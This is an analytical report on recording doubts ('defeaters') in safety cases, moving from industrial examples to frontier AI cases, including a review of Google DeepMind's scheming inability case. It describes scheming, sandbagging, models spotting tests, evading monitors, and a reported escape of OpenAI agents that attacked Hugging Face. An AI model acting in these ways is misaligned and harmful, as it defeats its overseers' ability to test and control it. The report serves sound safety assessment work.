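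The card also contains small errors, even though the designers chose it as their example. It attaches the defeater to claim C3.2, while the accompanying text attaches it to G1.2. It also treats two of eight test flights as breaking a two-second limit because the drone took more than 1.5 seconds to begin evasive action, but a delay of more than 1.5 seconds can still be within two. A form with more than twenty fields has many places for mistakes, and a completed one can look more rigorous than it is.

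The second case study is a DNA circuit, a set of molecules that performs logic through chemical reactions and might one day control the release of a drug. The claim is that the circuit reliably records the order in which its inputs arrive. In laboratory tests, its timing drifted with the concentration of the inputs and the length of the short sections where strands first bind. The card lists this defeater as mitigated because the designers limited the concentrations and set the binding sections to between five and seven units long. According to the card, though, the drift appeared consistently at six to seven units, which is within that range. New tests gave timings within 5% of the predictions, so the fix may well work, but a reviewer should ask why it works at those lengths.

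The severity and rationale fields make padding easier to spot. M's developer would have to explain why a power cut during the tests matters, and a reader could see a long row of low-severity entries. But the developer would grade the severity, and any doubt the developer left out would have no card. Gohar and colleagues accept that defeater hacking remains possible, and suggest formal criteria for completeness, automated searches of failure records and third-party assessment.

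Nobody has measured how long the cards take to fill in. If each took an hour, which is a guess, cards for all 105 defeaters in the CERN case would take about 13 working days, adding 14% to the total time. An author could reasonably fill in cards only for open doubts, residual doubts and those dismissed without much evidence.

### Who writes the reports, and which projects they leave out

Simon Diemert co-wrote the 2020 report, both papers on the CERN case, the air traffic control example and the interview study. The CERN team wrote its argument in Socrates, software from Diemert's firm. Bloomfield helped design the method behind the autonomous-systems templates, and Hobbs had criticised ordinary safety cases for confirmation bias before QNX changed its approach. These people know the methods well, and some of their reports are candid. Hobbs calls some of QNX's discoveries trivial, and the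 CERN paper lists the defeaters the team got wrong. But they chose which projects to write about, and nearly all of them wanted the method to succeed.

None of the projects had a comparison group. QNX comes closest because it had assured the same product six times without defeaters, but other things besides the method may have changed between 2016 and 2018.

Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and Viger and colleagues know of only a handful of attempts to measure the benefits of writing one. A company that records its doubts and finds nothing new has little to publish. One that finds a dangerous flaw has good reason not to publish it, and Hobbs remarks that exposing weaknesses may not suit a company trying to get an inadequate product certified. Published reports therefore probably overrepresent projects that found moderate, fixable problems. The closest thing to a record of failure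 comes from the interviews, where three of the 19 people recalled a project in which assessing confidence had done more harm than good. All three had also worked on projects where it helped, and their answers covered every method they had used to assess confidence.

A company that certifies the same product every year or two could run a better test fairly cheaply. One team would write defeaters for half of the branches while another reviewed the other half in the ordinary way for the same number of days. The teams would then swap halves without seeing each other's findings. An outside engineer would grade how serious each problem was without knowing which team had found it.

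## Defeaters in safety cases written for frontier AI

QNX had six earlier safety cases for comparison, and the CERN team studied a machine that had run for years. Frontier AI developers have neither, so the two most detailed attempts to write defeaters against a frontier AI safety case use a template and a fictional company. Stephen Barrett led both, and Robin Bloomfield, who helped design Assurance 2.0, co-wrote the second.

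### A claim about novel cyberattacks

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a template from the UK's AI Security Institute. Like M's case, the template is an inability argument. Its top-level claim is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. One branch is the claim about novel cyberattacks that Feakins and colleagues criticised for resting directly on evidence. Barrett and colleagues wrote an argument for that branch, with invented details. Part of it runs roughly as follows.

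- Claim: it takes at most 7 days to detect a novel type of attack and take the AI system offline.
  - Monitoring detects every novel attack within 1 day.
    - D1: but some past attacks went undetected for many weeks.
  - The developer revises the safety case within 5 days of detection.
  - The developer takes the system offline within 1 day of the top-level claim becoming false.
    - Side claim: tests of the shutdown procedure represent real conditions.
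      - D2: unless managers under pressure keep the system online.
  - Side claim: these three steps follow each other without delay.

Another part of the argument is that 7 days is short enough, because no novel attack has caused more than $1 billion of damage in the 7 days after its detection. Barrett and colleagues point out that this counts only financial damage. The first part also measures time from the start of the attack, while the second measures it from detection, so the argument omits any damage done before detection.

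Barrett and colleagues think D1 is probably true. They then suppose that the only remaining doubt is a minor one about how quickly monitoring detects an attack, and try to accept it as residual doubt. Assurance 2.0 requires an estimate of the risk to do this, but nobody understands a novel attack in advance, which is why the template relied on monitoring. They suspect this problem will be common in frontier AI, and suggest putting more emphasis on resilience. If they are right, developers will often be unable to justify accepting a doubt in the way Assurance 2.0 intends.

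High confidence is also hard to reach. Barrett and colleagues gave the three items of evidence and four side claims illustrative confidences between 0.6 and 0.9. Multiplying these gives 0.17 for the 7-day claim. The doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts rule guarantees no minimum confidence. Reaching 95% confidence in the claim by either method would require about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components. A case with 100 such components would require 99.95% for each.

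### Which doubt to investigate first

A team using Assurance 2.0 has to resolve every defeater eventually, but the order affects how soon it discovers a fatal problem and how much work it has to redo. Barrett and colleagues propose three steps:

1. Investigate defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument.
2. Investigate those that would force the widest changes to the system or the argument if sustained.
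3. Score the rest, and start with the highest score.

The score is

(w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort)

Here "probability" is the chance that the defeater will be sustained, "impact" is how much refuting it would raise confidence in the top-level claim, and "effort" is the team's estimate of the work needed, from 0 to 1. The team chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ beforehand. With every weight set to 1, and the 7-day claim standing in for the top-level claim, the example gives:

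| | D1: attacks go undetected | D2: managers delay the shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Impact | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score | 1.38 | 0.85 |

The impact of D1 is 0.08 because refuting it would raise confidence in the monitoring evidence from 0.6 to an assumed 0.85, which would raise confidence in the 7-day claim from 0.17 to 0.25.

Impact barely affects the result, since without it the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81. Barrett and colleagues note that the impacts are about ten times smaller than the probabilities, and recommend checking how sensitive the ranking is to the weights. A more serious problem is that the formula adds numbers that belong to opposite outcomes. The probability is the chance that the defeater is true, while the impact is the confidence the team gains if it is false. Multiplying the impact by the chance of refuting the defeater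 gives the expected gain in confidence, which is 0.02 for D1 and about 0.01 for D2.

Dividing by effort also favours trivial doubts. If a team assigns a doubt about a missing log file a probability of 0.02, an impact of zero and an effort of 0.01, that doubt scores 2, ahead of D1. Setting a minimum value for effort would help, as would adding a term for the harm that could follow if the defeater were true.

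The first step may also miss defeaters it should catch. Assurance 2.0 moves doubts about an inference into side claims, and D2 attacks one of these. Goodenough and colleagues would probably call D2 an undercutting defeater, since a successful shutdown test may not show what managers would do in a real emergency. Barrett and colleagues decide that D2 does not affect a reasoning step, so they move on to the score.

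The second step is good advice, though. M's developer could spend a month on more runs to rule out a low success rate (UC3a), then learn that the testers' tools were poor (UC3b). It would then have to repeat all the runs, so it should investigate the tools first.

Barrett and colleagues suggest using a panel of language models to estimate the probability of each defeater. They used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small model, with 40 different expert roles. The instances received a summary of each other's estimates and revised their own for up to five rounds. The panel gave seven of the template's eight defeaters a probability between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, about models that scheme, 19%.

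Ten repetitions produced similar numbers, which Barrett and colleagues count as an advantage, but a panel made from one model could repeat the same mistake ten times. The seven estimates are also nearly equal, so they are little use for ranking. Barrett and colleagues first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, where it was better calibrated than the site's own forecasts. But doing well on general forecasting questions doesn't show that the panel can judge whether a monitoring system would miss an attack.

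### A register with seventeen unresolved doubts

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent, based on Google's Gemini 2.5, to write software for the robots. A team of four spent 12 weeks on the study, in which they both wrote the case and acted as the decision-maker.

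The top-level claim is that the chance of the agent causing unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, a death or more than one casualty. The most developed part of the case concerns scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues its own aims. This part combines checks on the agent's code, physical limits on the robots, and an argument that the agent lacks the ability to scheme successfully. The team borrowed the last argument from a safety case that Google DeepMind wrote for its own use of the model.

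The team's register contains 18 defeaters. Each has a category, a target in the argument, a status and a severity. Eleven concern the agent's supposed inability, four concern the controls, and three concern the structure of the case. Thirteen are open, four more are unresolved under other labels, and one no longer applies because the team withdrew the assumption it attacked. The team has not refuted any. These six give a sense of the range:

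| No. | Defeater, shortened | Category | Status | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Protections that should be independent may fail for the same reason | Control | Open | High |
| 4 | One control has no precedent, so nobody knows how well it should work | Control | Unresolved | Moderate |
| 6 | "Basic situational awareness" (roughly, the model's knowledge of its own circumstances) is too vague to test | Inability | Open | Moderate |
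| 12 | The model may recognise a test and change its behaviour | Inability | Open | High for this branch only |
| 16 | Nobody has derived the figure of 1 in 10,000 | Structural | Open | Moderate |
| 17 | Continued use of the agent may change how employees behave in unforeseeable ways | Structural | Open | High |

According to the register, more evidence or better arguments cannot resolve defeater 17. This defeater challenges the side claim that the team has identified all residual risks, and no study before deployment can rule out an effect that nobody can foresee. The team also cannot easily accept it as residual doubt, because Assurance 2.0 prohibits accepting significant residual doubts. The remaining option is to weaken the side claim, for example to "all foreseeable risks", and monitor the employees after deployment. A decision-maker could reasonably accept that, but the top-level claim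 would have to be weakened too.

Some entries are much easier to close than others. For example, a precise definition would resolve number 6. The severity of number 12 depends on the rest of the argument, because a model that fakes weakness in a test undermines the inability branch, but a robot's physical limits still hold. The team therefore plans to delete the inability branch.

The team also withdrew an assumption it had inherited from Google DeepMind's case, that oversight works as well against AI agents as against human employees. No measurement could provide evidence for or against the assumption, so it offered no protection, although nobody had shown it to be false. Withdrawing it also removed four doubts about oversight. The team kept the withdrawn assumption in the case as a record.

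The largest change was to the decision. With so many doubts unresolved, the team asked whether RobotCorp should keep paying to develop controls and gather evidence, instead of whether it should deploy the agent. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that their method "drove the engineering", and the change of decision supports that conclusion. But the study had no comparison group, and its authors include a designer of the method. They also invented RobotCorp, so they lost nothing by publishing a register with no refuted entries.

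### What other industries would add

RobotCorp's register has no columns for the person responsible for each doubt or the deadline for resolving it. This is a serious omission by the standards Feakins and colleagues describe. Safety engineers keep a hazard log, often linked to a tracking system that assigns someone to reduce each unacceptable risk. When risk remains, a named risk owner decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it, and the developer documents the steps it has taken. British regulators expect the owner to reduce a risk until reducing it further would cost grossly more than the benefit is worth.

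This rule would set a test for accepting residual doubts, which the label "minor" doesn't do. M's developer would have to show that the effort of trying better tools would be grossly disproportionate to the harm M might do. That would be hard to argue if the work took two engineers a month.

A hazard log can't replace a list of defeaters, however, because hazards are things that could go wrong with the system, such as M helping a criminal break into a hospital's network. Some defeaters concern the argument instead, such as the possibility that M's tests used poor tools.

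Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a company produces a safety case to rubber-stamp a decision. Their own short example shows how easily a gap can remain. A developer worries that its model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, so it trains the model to refuse, then trains it further because the first round is imperfect. At the end, the risk owner accepts that the first round may make the model flatter its users more, but nobody states how much of the weapons risk is left.

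### What developers and rules now ask for

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", admits they cannot yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, and says it is working on a framework to codify its practices. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaved.

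OpenAI defines a safety case as a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about risk. A claim tree with no recorded doubts can satisfy that definition. Investigations of past incidents could still be a good source of defeaters, because it is difficult to dismiss an incident as far-fetched once it has happened.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes and announced a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The review would be an obvious place to ask for a list of open defeaters. The post also gives an example of a sustained defeater changing a system. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone, and now trains frontier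 models without live internet access and combines several layers of protection.

That argument has the same weakness as RobotCorp's number 3, because the layers may fail together. For example, a model that has learned to hide its intentions might pass the behavioural tests and also evade the monitoring. OpenAI does continually look for one kind of defeater by having teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated system.

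The post also contains some evidence against D2, the doubt that managers would shut a system down. OpenAI says it has paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. But holding back an unreleased model is easier than withdrawing one that customers already use.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act. The framework's risk processes apply to models OpenAI has deployed externally and to some it uses internally. The September proposal covers an earlier stage, training.

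A rule that makes a developer state the conditions under which its safety justification would no longer hold requires undercutting defeaters, even if it does not use the word. Suppliers of parts for cars and railways already do something similar when they publish the conditions of use that their safety claims assume. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues want AI developers to do the same, because the Google DeepMind argument relied on oversight inside Google that a customer such as RobotCorp does not get. RobotCorp's own case includes such a condition. If the model version, its supporting software or its permissions change, the agent cannot add code to the product until RobotCorp has repeated its checks.

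An industry standard could eventually settle the matter. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027.

### When the author also writes the doubts

A developer knows things that an outsider may never learn, such as which tests the team abandoned or how often a run failed because of a broken tool. QNX's most instructive discovery came from its own programmers. But the developer usually also wants to release the system, which can lead to what Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe as motivated reasoning, where people start from the conclusion they need. A team could, for example, test a model on tasks so difficult that it was bound to fail, then take the failures as evidence of safety.

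They propose that the developer make the strongest case for safety and that other people try to break it, first within the team, then elsewhere in the company, and finally outside it. The developer revises the case after each round. Like the SCSC working group, they compare this to a trial, and expect the biases of the two sides to roughly cancel out. The comparison is too optimistic for AI because an outside reviewer may see only what the developer chooses to share, and the developer often makes the final decision.

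Some evidence supports a round of outside review. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch. One of the people involved attributed the finding partly to the reviewers' mindset, since they weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

The RobotCorp study contains a small example of the same effect. One of its techniques is to ask whether a case seems consistent only because it leaves out awkward facts or draws the system's boundary too narrowly. The team asked this about its own case and reported no problems. It then compared the case with guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority on employees who turn against their employer, and found several gaps. The team had not considered that the agent might manipulate employees or help an outsider gain access to RobotCorp's systems. The second gap arose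 because the team had left deliberate misuse to a separate safety case, the sort of narrow boundary that the earlier question was meant to expose.

The AI Security Institute's template includes the defeaters that evaluators may bias their tests under pressure and that developers have reasons not to shut a system down. A company's safety team would find these harder to raise than government researchers do, because the team would be writing about its own managers rather than about companies in general.

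Readers should therefore be suspicious of a list on which every doubt has an answer. If half of all developers record their doubts candidly, half record only those they can answer, and a candid developer manages to answer everything one time in five, then there is an 83% chance (0.5 / 0.6) that a list with no open doubts came from a selective developer. These proportions are invented, but suspicion is still warranted unless selective lists are rare or complete answers are common. If companies learn that readers think this way, some will leave a few harmless doubts open to appear candid.

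A standard set of questions makes selection harder because others can see which questions a developer skipped. Barrett and colleagues provide a checklist for cyber inability arguments, and its best questions are specific. One asks whether key terms keep the same meaning throughout, giving the example of "uplift" being defined more strictly near the top of the argument than lower down. Others are nearly useless, such as "Have you acknowledged that some risks remain inherently unpredictable?", which any developer can tick without doing any work.

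### Safety documents that an AI helped to write

Graydon and Lehman's concern that engineers learn less when a model drafts the safety case also matters to whoever has to approve the case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues note that a good safety case used to be evidence that its authors understood the system, and worry that this may no longer be true because of AI drafting and pressure to work faster. A register of defeaters has the same weakness. A model can easily list many plausible doubts with a status and severity for each, and a reader can't tell from the table whether anyone investigated them.

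The risk is greater when the model under assessment helps to write the documents. RobotCorp's case covers the possibility that the coding agent leaves out hazards or understates the weight of defeaters, and the fact that any tests it writes would count as evidence about its own code. The case therefore gives no weight to anything the agent writes until someone has independently confirmed it.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also want decision-makers to show that they understand the safety case. Decision-makers would state in writing what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. They would also take tests, such as explaining the argument unaided, predicting what would change if a control proved unreliable, and finding an error that an expert had planted in the case. The planted error could be a defeater wrongly marked as resolved. The team has designed these tests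 but has not yet tried them on anyone.

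## An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case using defeaters

The inability argument that the RobotCorp team plans to delete came from a real paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in May 2025. The paper includes a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argue that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, even if it had aims that its developers did not share. They drew the argument as a claim tree and listed defeaters against it. In April 2026 an outside team published a review of that tree, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, and added its own defeaters. Comparing the two lists shows what outside reviewers can find after a developer has recorded its own doubts.

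### The argument under review

The argument is about a model's stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of itself and its surroundings, and its ability to use that knowledge and look for more. The argument tree is roughly as follows, with the reviewers' numbering.

- C1: AI model X, in deployment Y, could not cause severe harm even if misaligned.
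  - C1.1: to cause severe harm, a misaligned AI needs both abilities.
    - C1.1.1: it needs the stealth of the most skilled humans.
      - C1.1.1.1: oversight works at least as well on AI as on people.
      - C1.1.1.2: people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.
      - C1.1.1.3: oversight of AI is at least as strong as oversight of people.
    - C1.1.2: it needs basic situational awareness.
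  - C1.2: model X lacks at least one of the two abilities.
    - C1.2.1: it lacks the stealth of the most skilled humans.
      - C1.2.1.1: the stealth tests reflect what real scheming requires.
      - C1.2.1.2: the model does worse than humans on those tests.
    - C1.2.2: it lacks basic situational awareness.
      - C1.2.2.1: a model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic awareness.
      - C1.2.2.2: the model fails those tests.

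If C1.1 and C1.2 are both true, C1 follows. The argument also includes redundancy, because the developers only have to show that the model lacks one of the two abilities.

C1.1.1 depends on a comparison with employees. Phuong and colleagues argue that company oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their employer. An AI under similar oversight would therefore need to be as stealthy as those few to succeed.

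The evidence for C1.2 is sixteen tests, five of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model has to do something subversive and then alter or delete the traces. In another, it has to phrase prohibited content so that a monitor misses it. In most of the awareness tests, the model works on a Linux computer and has to realise that it cannot finish its task without changing a configuration file. The models Google DeepMind tested mostly failed.

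Google DeepMind has since used the same tests on a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro. According to the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model solved 3 of 11 awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges, and did not reach the company's critical capability levels for misalignment. The company has not set explicit risk acceptance criteria for these results because it considers the methods too new.

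### The doubts the developers had already listed

The reviewers' final list marks ten defeaters as ones that Google DeepMind had already named. Five attack the comparison with employees:

- An AI may have some other superhuman skill, such as writing code that people cannot follow, that lets it do harm without triggering oversight.
- It may act too fast for its overseers.
- It may have more opportunities to do harm than an employee, and so need less stealth.
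- Oversight of AI may be weaker than oversight of people, especially if reviewers face large volumes of AI-written code.
- Economic pressure may lead the developer to weaken oversight.

The other five challenge the tests. Both sets of tests may be too hard or too specific to show what the model could do elsewhere. Scores on both may be too low because the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability or because the model was sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). The human baselines for stealth are also few and noisy.

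Several of these defeaters would be enough to invalidate the case if they held. Phuong and colleagues called them important but expected the case to hold in the near future, including for immediate successors of the model within four months. The reviewers object that the developers neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0, all ten defeaters are therefore open and the top-level claim is unsupported.

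Leaving ten doubts open suggests candour, though it is easier to be candid in a research paper than in a document that a company needs for permission to release a product.

### How the reviewers worked

Stephen Barrett led the team of six. The published review has seven authors, including Robin Bloomfield. Team members each worked on the project about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with Google DeepMind. Phuong clarified the intended top-level claim before the project began, and the company could comment on a draft near the end.

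The team worked in seven steps:

1. They studied the CAE notation and Assurance 2.0.
2. Each member read the safety case alone and wrote down initial doubts.
3. They examined the scope of the case, asking what the top-level claim meant, which system it covered and how long it was supposed to hold.
4. They built a model of the system and worked out ways in which it could cause severe harm.
5. Two members went through every element of the argument looking for defeaters, one branch each, and then criticised each other's work.
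6. Other members looked for counter-examples, read the sources that the developers had cited, and judged how strongly the test results supported the claims.
7. The team wrote three counter-cases.

The third step produced serious findings before the reviewers had looked closely at the tree. The developers never defined "severe harm" in the safety case. In another paper, Google DeepMind describes it as harm to humanity on a significant scale and leaves society to set the threshold. The reviewers could not assess a claim with no threshold, so they counted harm as severe if a single incident caused more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

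The phrase "internal deployment" was also ambiguous. It could mean use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. The case relies on the AI lacking certain abilities, but the reviewers noticed that the developers were working to improve some of them, since an AI agent that understands its situation is more useful. They concluded that the case should state what observation would show that it no longer holds.

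In the fourth step, the reviewers found that the tests covered only the language model itself, one of eleven components in their model of the system. The others include memory, tools, safety monitors and the people who approve or stop the AI's work. One possible route to harm starts with a safety researcher who tests a model in a badly isolated environment, with a privileged account and open internet access. The model collects passwords, sends them outside and keeps a foothold there. The reviewers list stealth and situational awareness as helpful for this, but not necessary. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, three months after the review came out, is some independent reason to take this route seriously, although it didn't involve Google DeepMind's models.

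The reviewers spent much of the four person-months producing material that a developer would normally supply, such as the system model and the analysis of routes to harm. They write that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early on obvious grounds and asked for the missing documents. So four person-months is a poor estimate of the effort needed for the search for defeaters alone.

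### Where the new doubts fell

The fifth step produced a list of 20 defeaters, each attached to a numbered claim. Ten came from the developers, and the reviewers added ten more.

| Part of the argument | Named by the developers | Added by the reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C1: the top-level claim | 0 | 1 |
| C1.1: severe harm needs both abilities | 0 | 3 |
| C1.1.1: the comparison with employees | 5 | 1 |
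| C1.1.2: the need for situational awareness | 0 | 2 |
| C1.2.1: the stealth tests | 3 | 1 |
| C1.2.2: the awareness tests | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

Ten slightly overstates the number of new doubts the reviewers raised. One is that the pass mark for the awareness tests may be arbitrary, but the reviewers elsewhere quote the developers calling their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". Three others are versions of the same doubt, that the model's surroundings may supply the awareness it lacks. That leaves about seven distinct new doubts.

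The location of the reviewers' additions matters more than their number. Half of them (the three on C1.1 and the two on C1.1.2) concern the assumption that severe harm requires both abilities. The developers had recorded doubts about the comparison with employees and about the tests, but none about this assumption.

Two of the defeaters, D1.1-1 and D1.1-2, challenge C1.1 directly. D1.1-1 is the objection that a stealthy model with no situational awareness could still cause severe harm, because someone may put the relevant information in its prompt. D1.1-2 is the objection that a model with situational awareness but no stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight. If both objections hold, either ability alone is enough to make a model dangerous, so the developers have to show that the model lacks both.

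This would remove the reserve in the argument. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that the model lacks stealth and 80% confident that it lacks awareness. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that it lacks at least one is 96%, but the chance that it lacks both is only 64%. The judgements aren't independent, because sandbagging or poor tools would spoil both sets of tests. If they were always right or wrong together, even the developers' version, which needs only one of them to be right, would give only 80%. So the reserve was smaller than it looked even before the reviewers challenged it.

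Defeater D1.1.1.2-1 is attached to the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The tree's evidence for this claim is labelled "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers looked for both in the paper and found only a short paragraph about how oversight of employees has worked in the past. They ask for evidence of how well reviewers and monitors perform under realistic attack. Anyone who checked whether the evidence in each box existed would have found this gap without using defeaters.

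Defeater D1.2.2.1-2 is that the awareness tests are too narrow. Each test runs in a single session, so none can detect awareness that builds up over weeks through stored memory. The reviewers suggest tests with memory and several sessions.

The reviewers checked the literature behind C1.1.2, which the developers had labelled expert consensus. One of the two papers cited for it, by Richard Ngo and colleagues, also discusses ways AI can go wrong without situational awareness, such as by exploiting flaws in its reward. The reviewers concluded that the two papers support a weaker claim, that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. The papers do not show that "basic" awareness is the right threshold.

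### Accidents that nobody had to hide

The reviewers also looked for counter-examples to C1.1.1.2. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases a single change went through normal channels and the controls failed to stop it. The reviewers conclude that severe harm does not require exceptional stealth.

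These examples are weaker than they appear. Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. The reviewers put CrowdStrike's cost at $2 billion or more in the UK alone, but the headline of the article they cite gives "up to £2.3bn", an upper estimate. The outage probably still passes their threshold worldwide, but it is less clear that it meets Google DeepMind's description, which is harm to humanity on a significant scale. Both were also accidents, so they show that ordinary oversight can miss a disastrous change, but not how easily an AI could cause a disaster on purpose.

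A better example appears only briefly in an appendix. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, hid enormous unauthorised positions. The loss is well above the threshold, and Kerviel deliberately deceived his overseers. Google DeepMind could reply that he was one of the highly skilled few, in which case his example supports C1.1.1. But then it could not claim in C1.1.1.2 that people under ordinary oversight "cannot" cause severe harm. It would have to claim that few of them can, and estimate how few.

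### What the test results support

Two reviewers weighed the test results for each claim in the spirit of Good's measure, but they used categories instead of numbers because they thought any probabilities would be highly subjective.

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The stealth tests reflect what real scheming requires | Moderate |
| The model does worse than humans on them | Moderate |
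| The model lacks the stealth of the most skilled humans | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic awareness | Weak |
| The model fails those tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks the awareness it would need | Weak |

For both abilities, the results are moderately good evidence of how the model performs on these tasks but weak evidence of what it could do in real use, with tools, memory and a stream of information about its surroundings.

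The reviewers also found that nine of the eleven awareness tests depend on the same insight about a configuration file. Another involves repairing a broken tool, and the last involves finding information in logs, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. To illustrate the difference with an invented figure, suppose that a model with real situational awareness would fail any distinct test half of the time. Eleven independent failures would then favour "no awareness" by 2,048 to 1, but three would favour it by only 8 to 1.

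The reviewers found two of the five stealth tests informative, the ones about covering tracks and evading a monitor. They found a test of long-term strategic rule-breaking less informative because a model could fail it through poor planning. Another test measures whether a model can sway people's decisions without their noticing, which current models did 35% to 56% of the time. The reviewers think this test measures persuasion more than stealth.

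The reviewers wrote that weighing the evidence was valuable because it forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs were "not directly useful". They recommend it only if time permits. This fits their other findings. A developer can act on the observation that nine tests are nearly the same, and the labels "moderate" and "weak" add little to it.

### Three counter-cases

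Each counter-case challenges a main part of the argument. A successful one would show only that the safety case does not justify its conclusion, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm. Bloomfield and Rushby originally proposed arguing that the top-level claim is false, which is harder.

The first counter-case challenges the use of test results with six arguments, and the reviewers consider any one of them sufficient if it is strong enough. The sandbagging argument is the most damaging. A model with even modest awareness would have the means and a motive to do badly on purpose in tests of awareness, so the developers have to assume part of what the tests are supposed to show. A related argument is that a model may understand its situation but choose not to act on that understanding, which looks the same from outside as not understanding.

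Another of the six arguments starts from the standard for systems that can cause severe harm, which typically requires engineers to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. Google DeepMind could instead combine moderate confidence with a record of safe use, as in aviation, but the record would also look clean if a model were scheming successfully.

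The second counter-case is about human oversight. The reviewers argue that Google DeepMind never describes its oversight in practical terms, such as who can stop the model and how quickly. Many copies of one model may make the same mistake at once, whereas employees differ. People also tire of alerts and come to trust a system that is usually right. And if AI writes some of the monitoring software, the oversight is no longer independent of what it oversees.

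The third counter-case is that tests of a model are never enough without assurance about the organisation behind it. Google DeepMind would also need to show, for example, that an updated version still matches the one it tested, that the model could not have tampered with the testing software, and that someone has the authority to resist commercial pressure. This argument is a reasonable summary of practice in aviation and medicine, but it would apply to nearly every safety case that an AI company has published. The reviewers acknowledge this and describe the gaps as the current state of the field. They also praise Google DeepMind's case as unusually explicit for a public justification for releasing a frontier model.

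### What the defeater method added

The review is good evidence that a second group can find important weaknesses in a safety case that its writers missed, but much weaker evidence that the group needed defeaters to find them. The reviewers describe several kinds of work, and only some of it was a search for defeaters.

| Finding | Work that addressed it |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody had defined severe harm, the system or its surroundings | Standard questions about the top-level claim |
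| Either ability alone may be enough | Search of every element for defeaters |
| The evidence about oversight of people was missing | Search for defeaters, and reading the paper |
| Nine of the eleven awareness tests are much the same | Comparison of the tests |
| Ordinary oversight has missed disastrous changes | Search for counter-examples |
| The case says nothing about the organisation | Comparison with other industries |

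The second row is the strongest case for the method. The developers had written their own defeaters but hadn't challenged the "needs both" step. The reviewers did, after a rule required them to stop at every box. They say that many of the concerns they later developed were immediately evident at the first reading, at least when they pooled everyone's notes, but they don't say which ones, so it is unclear whether the rule was necessary.

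The members who knew more about AI, AI testing and safety engineering found more on the first reading. This suggests that expertise matters more than procedure, but the review gives no figures, and six people are too few to separate the effects of the two. The members had also finished studying CAE and Assurance 2.0 the week before, so the method may explain some of what they noticed immediately.

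At the end of the project, the team went back to its initial notes and found four significant points that it had never developed:

- The case asks whether the model could scheme, not whether it would.
- It treats the ability to scheme as all or nothing, when a model might have part of it.
- A model does not need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
- The developers call it an inability argument but rely on human oversight, which is a different kind of argument.

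The first two have no entry among the 20 defeaters, so the final list was incomplete by the team's own standards. Without the written notes, nobody could have checked what was missing, but nobody picked up those two points during six weeks of structured work. Assigning each early doubt to a person, as safety engineers do in a hazard log, might have helped.

Some findings also have no natural place on the tree. A defeater must target a box, and Google DeepMind's tree had no box about safety culture or software updates. It lacked side claims too, such as a claim that the developers had considered every route to harm. The reviewers could have attached the other routes they found to that claim. Instead, they had to bring in a model of the system and knowledge of other industries.

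In the review's first step, six people independently read the same document and wrote down their doubts. Publishing the six lists would have taken almost no extra work and allowed a capture-recapture estimate of how many doubts all six missed. The later search for defeaters allows no such estimate because its two members each took a different branch.

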